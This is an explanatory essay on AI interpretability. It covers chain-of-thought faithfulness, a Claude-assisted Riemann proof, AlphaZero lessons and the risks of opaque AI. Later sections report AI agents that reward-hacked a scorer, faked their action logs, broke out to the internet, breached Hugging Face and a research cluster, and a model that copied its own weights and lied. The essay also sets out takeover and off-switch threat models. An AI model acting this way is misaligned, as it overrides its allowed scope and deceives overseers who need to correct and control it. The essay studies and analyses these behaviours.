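Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read this text without special tools. It is also part of the model's computation, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. On a problem too long to solve in one pass, the model may need to write down intermediate results, like a person doing long division on paper. But the model's design doesn't guarantee that the text mentions everything that influenced the answer.

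A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the method it used, as an arithmetic example from Anthropic's 2025 work shows. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to find the last digit, then combined the results. Asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the method the researchers had traced.

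*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four widely used tests, which Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023.

| Test | What researchers do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Ask for the answer without any reasoning | The answer is the same |
| Added mistakes | Insert an error into the reasoning | The answer does not change |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning | The answer changes |
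| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with meaningless text | The answer is the same |

Other researchers use hints. In 2025, a team at Anthropic asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. When the hint changed the answer, the team checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison, which found that reasoning models were much more faithful than other models, meaning their text matched their real reasons more often. But that comparison used only one type of hint, and a model can be much more faithful than others and still be faithful less than half the time.

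*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models on school mathematics problems and on judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. It removed one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". Some models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step did depend on their steps. With Grok-4's reasoning mode on, only 1.4% of the sentences were necessary for film reviews, a smaller share than with it off.

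These figures probably make the chain of thought look worse than it is. If a model can recognize a hostile film review at a glance, as most people can, its reasoning is unnecessary but not dishonest. The test also misses steps that appear twice. If a solution states in two places that a shirt costs $20, removing just one of those sentences won't change the answer, even if the model relied on that price.

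The tests also don't all measure the same thing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on others. A chain of thought is therefore useful evidence about what a model is doing, especially on hard problems that it can't solve without writing, but the absence of a reason from the chain is very weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

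Monitoring a model through its chain of thought may become less useful as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor this way than earlier models, Gizmodo reported. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

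A design called the looped Transformer could make AI reasoning even harder to follow. It passes a model's activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of the technique alarmed several AI safety experts, mainly because they expected other companies to extend it until people could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all.

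### Falling behind or catching up?

Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Two leading research teams have also become less ambitious. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had made a similar change, from seeking a full understanding of the mechanisms to favouring work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

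Neither team would likely have made this change if it had expected a complete explanation soon. But the decisions aren't evidence that understanding is getting worse. One of Lindsey's reasons is growing demand for interpretability in investigations of real incidents, which suggests that the tools have become useful.

The case that tools are catching up rests partly on AI doing more of the research. Cammarata's tools let him re-examine neurons he had been unable to interpret three years earlier, and an AI agent could in principle examine thousands of circuits while a human examined one. But it is hard to know when the agent is right, because there is often no known correct answer to compare its explanations with. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that agents' explanations appeared to agree with those of human experts, but that this agreement hid deeper problems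 with the evaluation.

Companies could also build models that are easier to read from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) added a layer of human-readable concepts to language models and trained them across a range of computing power spanning a factor of about 1,000. The concepts had only a small effect on how performance improved with computing power, and all four of the paper's measures of interpretability improved as computing power increased. This is encouraging because many researchers had feared that making a model readable would make it weaker. But the largest model in the study had eight billion parameters, while the largest commercial models have trillions.

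Tools for studying how AI models reach their answers improved a great deal in 2026, but the gap between what the most capable models can do and what people understand about them probably still widened. The best results came from models that were old, small or a few steps behind the newest ones, and the one method that needs no special tools became less reliable. This judgement is tentative because nobody has measured capability and understanding on the same scale.

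A better test of an explanation would be whether it predicts what a model will do when something changes. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) applies this test to the chain of thought. For example, if a model's reasoning attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, researchers can change the age and see whether the diagnosis changes. The same test would work for explanations from any other tool.

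To measure the trend, researchers could choose tasks near the limit of each new model's ability and give investigators a fixed budget, with any tools they liked. The investigators would write down why the model gave each answer. A separate team would then alter the inputs, including details that the explanation implied were irrelevant, and the investigators would predict each new answer. Their score would be

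S = (p − b) / (1 − b)

where p is the share of predictions they got right and b is the share that people got right without an explanation. If b is 60% and p is 90%, S is 0.75. If p fell to 80% for the next model and b stayed the same, S would fall to 0.5. A score that kept falling from one generation to the next would show that understanding was falling behind, and a rising one would show that it was catching up. The investigators would also need some models with a secret goal planted in them, since a model that behaves normally in every test might still have one.

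### An unreadable mechanism or superior thought?

Most of the opacity researchers have found so far comes from mechanisms they can't read, not from reasoning beyond human ability. In 2023, more than 98% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL had no explanation, even though the model was so limited that it often drifted off topic within a paragraph. When interpretability tools do work, they usually reveal ordinary steps, such as identifying Texas as the state that contains Dallas and then Austin as its capital. Claude adds two numbers in an unusual way, but even that method can be explained in a sentence.

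This evidence is biased, though, because the tools are best at finding ideas that people already have. The Jacobian lens can show only tokens in the model's vocabulary, and researchers name features after things they recognise. They might mistake a concept that no human has thought of for noise, or label it as the nearest familiar idea.

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, searched AlphaZero, the company's program that taught itself chess, for ideas that were new to people, and kept those that a weaker program could learn. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), summarising an extract from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins, reports that Kim then showed grandmasters positions in which AlphaZero had applied these ideas. The grandmasters became better at solving such positions, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the plan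 behind the moves.

In chess, at least, some of the opacity came from superior play, and teaching reduced it. Kim's method would have missed any idea that the weaker program couldn't learn. She also concedes that chess puzzles have no obvious equivalent in science, where a researcher also has to explain a method to colleagues.

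## What happens when a machine's result is correct but no human can follow it?

People can be sure that a machine's answer is right without understanding it. The clearest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026. Specialists certified it within a day, but two weeks later nobody could explain the whole argument.

### The hypothesis

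A prime number is a whole number above one that can be divided evenly only by itself and one, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1896 mathematicians proved a formula that estimates how many primes are below any number, but the true count is sometimes above the estimate and sometimes below it.

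The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes stays as close as possible to the formula's prediction. The best version of the formula predicts about 78,628 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498, so the error is 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error up to any number x above 2,657 is less than (√x · ln x) / (8π), which is about 550 for a million.

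Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which corresponds to a point on a plane and has two parts, the first called the real part. The sum works only when the real part is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other points. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that these other points all have a real part of exactly 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line. Computers had already confirmed this for trillions of zeros, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but no number of examples can rule out an exception further up.

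### What Alpöge released

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website instead of a conventional paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments so that software can check each step. The code was split into 175,187 files and was about seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of established mathematics. Only one file contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

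Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Lean code isn't convincing by itself either. According to the guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, the code must compile, the software must check the main theorem, and the proof may use only Lean's standard axioms.

Volunteers spent the next day running such checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then certified the proof on four criteria:

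1. **The statement is correct.** Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people built the library without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition and found an exact match.
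4. **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The first criterion depends on human judgement. Software can confirm that an argument proves the claim stated in a file, but not that this claim is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis is very short. In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. (Excluding 1 is harmless because the zeta function has no proper value there.) A number theorist can check this definition in a few minutes, however long the proof is.

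The fourth criterion relies on kernels, small programs that check whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Lean has had bugs, but a bug in one kernel is unlikely to recur in another that different people wrote in a different language, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent kernel accepted the full proof after about 28 minutes and another accepted all 1,468,418 of its definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. Two older checkers could not process the proof because they didn't support one type of object in it, but a newer version of one of them accepted it.

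The blog post Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions that some critics found vacuous intermediate definitions in the code. Such definitions might badly mislead anyone studying the code, for example if a programmer gave the name "elliptic curve" to something that isn't one. But they don't affect the theorem, because the kernel ignores names and the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

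### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

We can prove by algebra that the first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A picture also makes the reason obvious. Adding an L-shaped layer of three dots to a single dot makes a 2 × 2 square, adding a layer of five makes a 3 × 3 square, and so on. Both methods prove the result, but someone who has seen the picture can remember the reason and try the same idea on other shapes.

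The Lean check provides certainty that the result is correct without explaining why. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, made this distinction in remarks carried by HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. He said a reader who works through a normal paper should come away with a deep understanding of why the result is true. When he asked himself whether he understood this one, he answered, "Not yet." He thought the computer checked proofs far more strictly than he did, so he expected the proof to satisfy him once he had worked through it.

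Even Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof. He guided Claude towards the approach, but wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford University, called releasing a proof in that state "frankly completely outrageous", according to a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

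Mathematicians do have an outline of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides it into three stages:

1. Construct certain weighted sums over the primes up to x, and show that they stay below a ceiling only slightly higher than √x throughout some stretches of the number line, however far along it one looks.
2. Show that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would be incompatible with this ceiling.
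3. Use the symmetry of the zeta function. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4 and so on, any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image to the right, so they must all be on it.

Number theorists understand the second and third stages well, but the first is hard. It uses a chain of about √x transformations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain of that length. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. As a much simpler example, a whole number between 0 and a million that is divisible by 2²⁰ has to be 0, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

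The two most careful attempts at a readable account both leave a gap in the first stage. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working draft that rests on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) is much shorter, but Holtz says she has not derived one of the arithmetic bounds it needs. So by early December people could explain why the ceiling would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but not yet why the ceiling holds.

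### From decades of reading to a few months

Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he apologised and said that this had been a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he found large numbers funny and, since he couldn't produce anything readable, had decided to "lengthmaxx". Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, still gave the figure as fact on 4 December. ITHome used it to estimate that a shortened proof would fill fewer than 1,300 pages, so that estimate has no basis either.

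The code itself would fill about 340,000 pages at 50 lines to a page. A person reading 20 pages a day would need about 47 years to finish it.

But much of the length was unnecessary. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote. Volunteers who analysed the code found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of it, and the rest built tools for that argument. When they tried to delete everything the main theorems didn't use, they removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version wouldn't compile.

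On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released two much shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines with extensive notes for readers and the other of about 76,000 lines. In remarks reproduced by ITHome, Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across files, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Rubinstein and Sutherland each checked the compact version and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

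Other people have tried to write the argument out in ordinary mathematical language. Root.cz describes a 1,687-page account from the rh-lean-roadmap project and a 1,155-page one by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki.

| Version | Pages | Time to read at 20 pages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original code, at 50 lines to a page | About 340,000 | About 47 years |
| rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 | 12 weeks |
| Naskręcki | 1,155 | 8 weeks |
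| Rubinstein's incomplete draft | 265 | 2 weeks |

These times cover only turning the pages, and a mathematician may spend days on one difficult page. AI systems also did much of the writing, and nobody had independently reviewed either of the long accounts in full. These explanations are less certain than the theorem, because Lean's kernel checks only the formal proof and wouldn't detect a step misdescribed in ordinary language.

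### A human attempt, and the prize

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove a generalised Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been reviewing it for months and found it credible. Masullo said it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission". Within eight hours, several mathematicians had told Vakil about errors, which AI models had helped them find, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Vakil would not vouch even for the proof's strategy.

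For a few days, then, mathematicians could trust a machine's proof that they couldn't follow, but not the human proof, which they could follow at least in principle. A proof written by a human isn't always readable or reliable. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, once finished a proof so convoluted that he wasn't sure it was right, and asked an expert in Lean whether the software could check it.

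The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis and had not decided by 4 December whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. No journal has yet published a complete account, so the institute could not award the prize before about the end of 2028.

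The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as "formally verified". The institute is waiting for a "rigorous human understanding", which it expects to be arduous to reach. It considers both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" principles behind its rules. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying the BBC, suggested instead that the decision was waiting for formal verification.

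### Navier–Stokes and the four-colour theorem

Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that its AI agents had settled a version of another of the institute's prize problems. This one concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down, with some quantity such as its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's result concerns a fluid pushed by an outside force, so even if it is correct, a fluid left to itself might never break down.

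Mathematicians' complaints about this result were partly about who deserved credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on related equations, noticed similarities between OpenAI's project and his own work. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

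Some people were also uneasy about how little humans had contributed. An OpenAI model solved the problem in less than four days, according to Știrile ProTV's *Ipoteza Riemann, rezolvată?*. Nestor Guillen, also at New York University, preferred the Riemann proof because a researcher had worked on it with an AI model, which he thought respected scientific practice more. Alpöge's involvement did not make the Riemann proof easier to read, though. UA.News reported that people had still not verified OpenAI's solution as confidently as the Riemann proof in December.

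Mathematicians have already faced a proof they couldn't check by hand. When Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, they supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one of more than 1,000 configurations, and the computer showed that whichever one it contained, an even smaller map would also need five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

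Mathematicians did not finish formally verifying the four-colour proof until 2005, according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. Verifying the Riemann proof took a day because Alpöge and Claude had written the argument in Lean from the start. Mathematicians also simplified the four-colour proof, reducing its list to 633 configurations by the late 1990s. But half a century after Appel and Haken's work, every accepted proof of the four-colour theorem still needs a computer.

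The four-colour theorem suggests that some results may never have a short explanation. Each configuration is simple enough, and the strategy fits in a paragraph, but perhaps nothing explains the theorem better than going through all the cases. If so, a superior mind would see nothing that people miss. The hard stage of the Riemann proof might also have no short explanation, although the progress in shortening it is a reason to expect one.

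### Move 37 and the grandmasters

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move about one time in 10,000. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals later explained how the stone helped it build influence across the centre of the board.

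The players' explanation used ordinary Go ideas, so the move was surprising but not incomprehensible. But they came up with that explanation themselves. AlphaGo provided only the move and its estimated probabilities, and nobody could be sure that the players' reasons were the ones behind its choice. The win didn't prove that the move was good, either, because a strong player can make a mistake and still win.

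Kim's experiment with AlphaZero, which she ran with Lisa Schut and other colleagues, tested more directly whether people could learn what a superhuman program knows. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts that the researchers had extracted from the program, in three stages:

1. They tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated several of the concepts.
2. They studied the same positions together with AlphaZero's moves.
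3. They tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. All four grandmasters improved, from 0% to 42%, 25% to 42%, 33% to 58% and 38% to 44%.

This is encouraging, because the lessons were short and contained no explanations in words. But only four people took part, and the smallest improvement amounts to about one extra position. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice alone might account for part of the gain. After the lessons, three of the four still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. A grandmaster could also learn to recognise the type of move AlphaZero tends to play without understanding why it works.

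### Beyond human understanding, or badly written?

One interpretation is that these are early examples of what the incomprehensibility claim describes. A machine found an argument that a specialist could not explain, even though it was in his own field. Mathematicians accepted it because software had checked it, then used AI systems to shorten and explain it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If machines produce hundreds of such proofs a year, there may not be enough specialists to study each one this closely.

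The other interpretation is that the Riemann proof was badly written. Its author released millions of lines with almost no comments, partly for fun, and within five days his colleagues had removed more than 99% of the lines. AI systems can write more clearly when someone asks them to. In August Anthropic published an earlier result by Claude about the zeros of the zeta function, along with Claude's own account of how it found the result and a paper explaining it. A person could also check every step of a formal proof against the rules. People still lack an overview, but mathematicians have often supplied one for difficult human proofs years after the proofs first appeared.

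The evidence so far favours the second interpretation. People had a correct outline within days and could point to the part they didn't understand, which would be surprising if the proof were beyond human thought. Two weeks is also too soon to call something incomprehensible. The first interpretation would look stronger if several good number theorists spent years on that part with help from AI systems and could still only confirm each step.

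Even then, other explanations would be possible, as the four-colour theorem shows. A better sign would be that some machines could use the idea to solve new problems while people who had studied it could not. The company Axiom Math has already announced an extension of the method to a wider family of zeta functions. Its code compiles, according to Root.cz, but it assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that it states them correctly.

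### Results that no kernel can check

Mathematics is the easiest case for people who have to rely on a machine they don't understand. A theorem has an exact statement, software can check every step of its proof, and a correct proof stays correct. Mathematicians can also take their time working out an explanation, because it is rarely urgent.

AI may also improve fastest in fields where people can check its results. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, machines will tend to exceed human understanding first in subjects where people can still catch their mistakes, though most important decisions have no such test.

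| Machine's output | How people can check it | What they may still not know after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Software verifies every step | Why the theorem is true |
| A move in chess or Go | Play many games from that position | Whether another move was better, and why |
| A new drug | Run clinical trials for several years | Rare or delayed harms, and how the drug works |
| An economic policy | Compare the outcome with forecasts | What would have happened under a different policy |

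Suppose an AI system advises a central bank to raise interest rates by two percentage points, and inflation falls over the next year. The bank can't rerun the year to find out whether inflation would have fallen anyway, or whether a smaller rise would have worked with fewer job losses. When a human economist gives such advice, her colleagues ask for her reasons and look for errors in them before anyone acts. Mathematicians who can't follow a machine's reasoning can still use the kernel to check it, but the bank's main check is following the reasoning itself.

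## Would machines we cannot understand be dangerous?

A central bank that follows a machine's advice it can't understand may adopt a bad policy. Worse, the machine may be pursuing a goal the bank doesn't want, without anyone finding out until it is too powerful to stop. The argument for this second danger depends on several premises besides the machine's opacity.

### From Good's proviso to catastrophe

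Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Gizmodo points out that people who quote him often omit this condition. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote more bluntly that the machines might bring about a utopia or exterminate the human race, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people.

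Giving a machine that aim is of little use unless people can tell whether they have succeeded. A docile machine would offer advice on how to control it, but so would a machine pretending to be docile. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over the years, the captives could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. The masters would be safe only if they understood the advice well enough to spot the trick.

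The path from opacity to catastrophe has four steps:

1. People build a very capable machine whose aims they cannot read.
2. They judge it by its behaviour, which looks the same whether its aims are good or it is behaving well only while people can still correct it.
3. Because it behaves well, they give it more power.
4. If its aims are bad, they find out only when it has enough power to resist correction.

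Good behaviour in a test can be weak evidence that a machine has good aims. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a new machine has bad aims, and they run a test that a machine with good aims always passes. If a machine with bad aims would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of bad aims to about 2%. But if such a machine can usually recognise the test, and so passes 99% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.9%. Repeating a test that the machine recognises would hardly help.

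The argument also needs these premises:

- The machine has aims, in the sense that it keeps steering towards some outcome and tries another method when one fails.
- Those aims conflict with what people want.
- The machine can act on its aims, for example by moving money or running software on other computers.
- People have come to depend on it so heavily that they can't simply switch it off. If it runs the hospitals and the power grid, switching it off might kill people that day.

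Opacity matters because it makes a conflict of aims hard to detect while people can still do something about it, but it doesn't make any of these premises true. AlphaFold is opaque, but it predicts the shapes of proteins and then stops, so it doesn't satisfy the first premise. A weapon that openly obeys a dictator could satisfy all four and still be fully understandable.

### Why different aims might lead to the same behaviour

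The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people can predict quite a lot of what a machine will do even if they can't read its aims. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a machine that keeps running, keeps the same aim, improves its own design, and has plenty of money, energy and computing power. Bostrom developed this idea under the name "instrumental convergence", meaning that very different final goals lead to the same subgoals. Omohundro (2008) thought that locking up the hardware wouldn't prevent a machine from improving itself, because to an intelligent system such impediments "just become problems to solve".

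Suppose a machine will produce 100 units of whatever it aims at if it keeps running, but only 50 if people switch it off halfway. If there is a 10% chance that they will, it will produce 95 units on average. If it can disable the off switch, and doing so reduces its output by 2 units, it will produce 98. Disabling the switch therefore serves its aim, whether the units are cured patients or forged banknotes.

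The same example also shows a weakness in the argument. If disabling the switch reduced output by 6 units, the machine would produce only 94 and would do better to leave the switch alone. A subgoal can be useful in principle without being worth the effort or the risk that people will notice. But more capable machines could probably disable the switch with less effort, so this objection weakens as machines improve.

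Another objection is that engineers don't pick goals at random. Even if most possible goals would give a machine a reason to resist being switched off, engineers could build one that aims to finish a report and to stop whenever someone tells it to, so that disabling the switch would count as a failure. This is a good answer to the claim that power-seeking is inevitable, but the engineers would still have to check that the machine had acquired the aim they intended.

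The argument also depends on the machine having a stable aim, comparing possible outcomes, and picking the one that serves that aim best. Today's language models may not work this way. A model can play a patient tutor in one conversation and a pirate in the next, and it isn't clear that it has any single aim to protect. Training models to complete long tasks may make them more consistent, but that is a claim about particular systems, which the idea of common subgoals doesn't establish.

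Experiments provide some evidence of such behaviour. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) describes tests by Apollo Research in which several leading models tried to disable oversight or deceive their developers. Claude 3 Opus once copied what it took to be its own parameters to another server, then lied about it. However, the researchers had strongly instructed the models to pursue a goal, so the tests are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it.

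Self-preservation might also slow an intelligence explosion. Good (1962) remarked that a "selfish" machine might not want to design a much better replacement for itself. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

People could predict such behaviour without understanding the machine. As with the AI system that builds power stations, they would foresee its methods but not know what goal they served. The methods alone could give people reason for alarm, and they could not be reassured without knowing the goal.

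### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but it meant the agents to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag.

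On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a shared storage system, where other agents found it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and found ways onto the internet. About 700 of them went on to help break into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and data.

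Most of this effort was pointless. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

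METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The table lists the reasons METR found in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. Most agents had more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
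|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI system sorted the agents by main motive, and METR had no time to check the results closely. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. OpenAI's own account gives more weight to the search for solutions, but either way the agents were after a passing score.

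They also recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part for ethical reasons, but METR found that such doubts very rarely changed what agents did.

The incident supports half of the argument about common subgoals. The agents collected credentials and access to other computers, often without a clear idea of how these would help. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were pursuing whatever might be useful to the group. But the agents showed little attachment to their survival. Some volunteered for experiments likely to crash their runs so that other agents could learn from the results. One gave up a very large remaining budget, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is less of a problem for Omohundro's argument than it seems,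 because he treats survival as only a means to an end, and this agent had concluded that it probably could no longer pass.

### Score-seeking, lost control or carelessness?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought the model had simply followed the goal it was given "in the cleverest way it could think of". Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by gaming a test instead of doing the task. He told Nolan he saw no sign of scheming or attempts to mislead users, either of which would have worried him more.

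He said this in July, before OpenAI and METR published reports that partly complicate his view. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked entries. All the fakes it found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the fakes would also have misled a person relying on those records. Agents also took on goals from each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

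Barrat's verdict that AI had slipped from human control is true of several days in July. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI's security alert didn't come until 19 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI then began shutting down the runs and regained control, but this did little to reassure Ó hÉigeartaigh. A kill switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it, and he said in Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* that a more capable model would have had "plenty of time" to find a way around one.

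Marcus blamed OpenAI. He wrote that a human there had launched the test and that a physical firewall or ordinary guardrails would have prevented the breach. The evidence OpenAI released in August mostly supports him. As early as late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought in much of its other work, and it calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

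Carelessness explains why nothing stopped the agents, but they tried partly because OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Better precautions might still leave some risk. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If 5% of agents would do so without those protections and 0.05% with them, ten out of 20,000 agents would still do it, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

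Ó hÉigeartaigh describes what the agents were trying to achieve, Barrat describes what OpenAI lost, and Marcus describes how the company let it happen, so all three can be largely right.

The incident was much less opaque than Vinge's singularity would be. The agents wrote down their reasons in more or less ordinary English, and OpenAI could have understood them at the time if anyone had been reading. Even afterwards, there was so much text that people struggled to keep up. METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. A similar incident would be much harder to reconstruct if a future model did more of its reasoning without writing it down, as some newer models already can.

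### Machines that "do not want anything"

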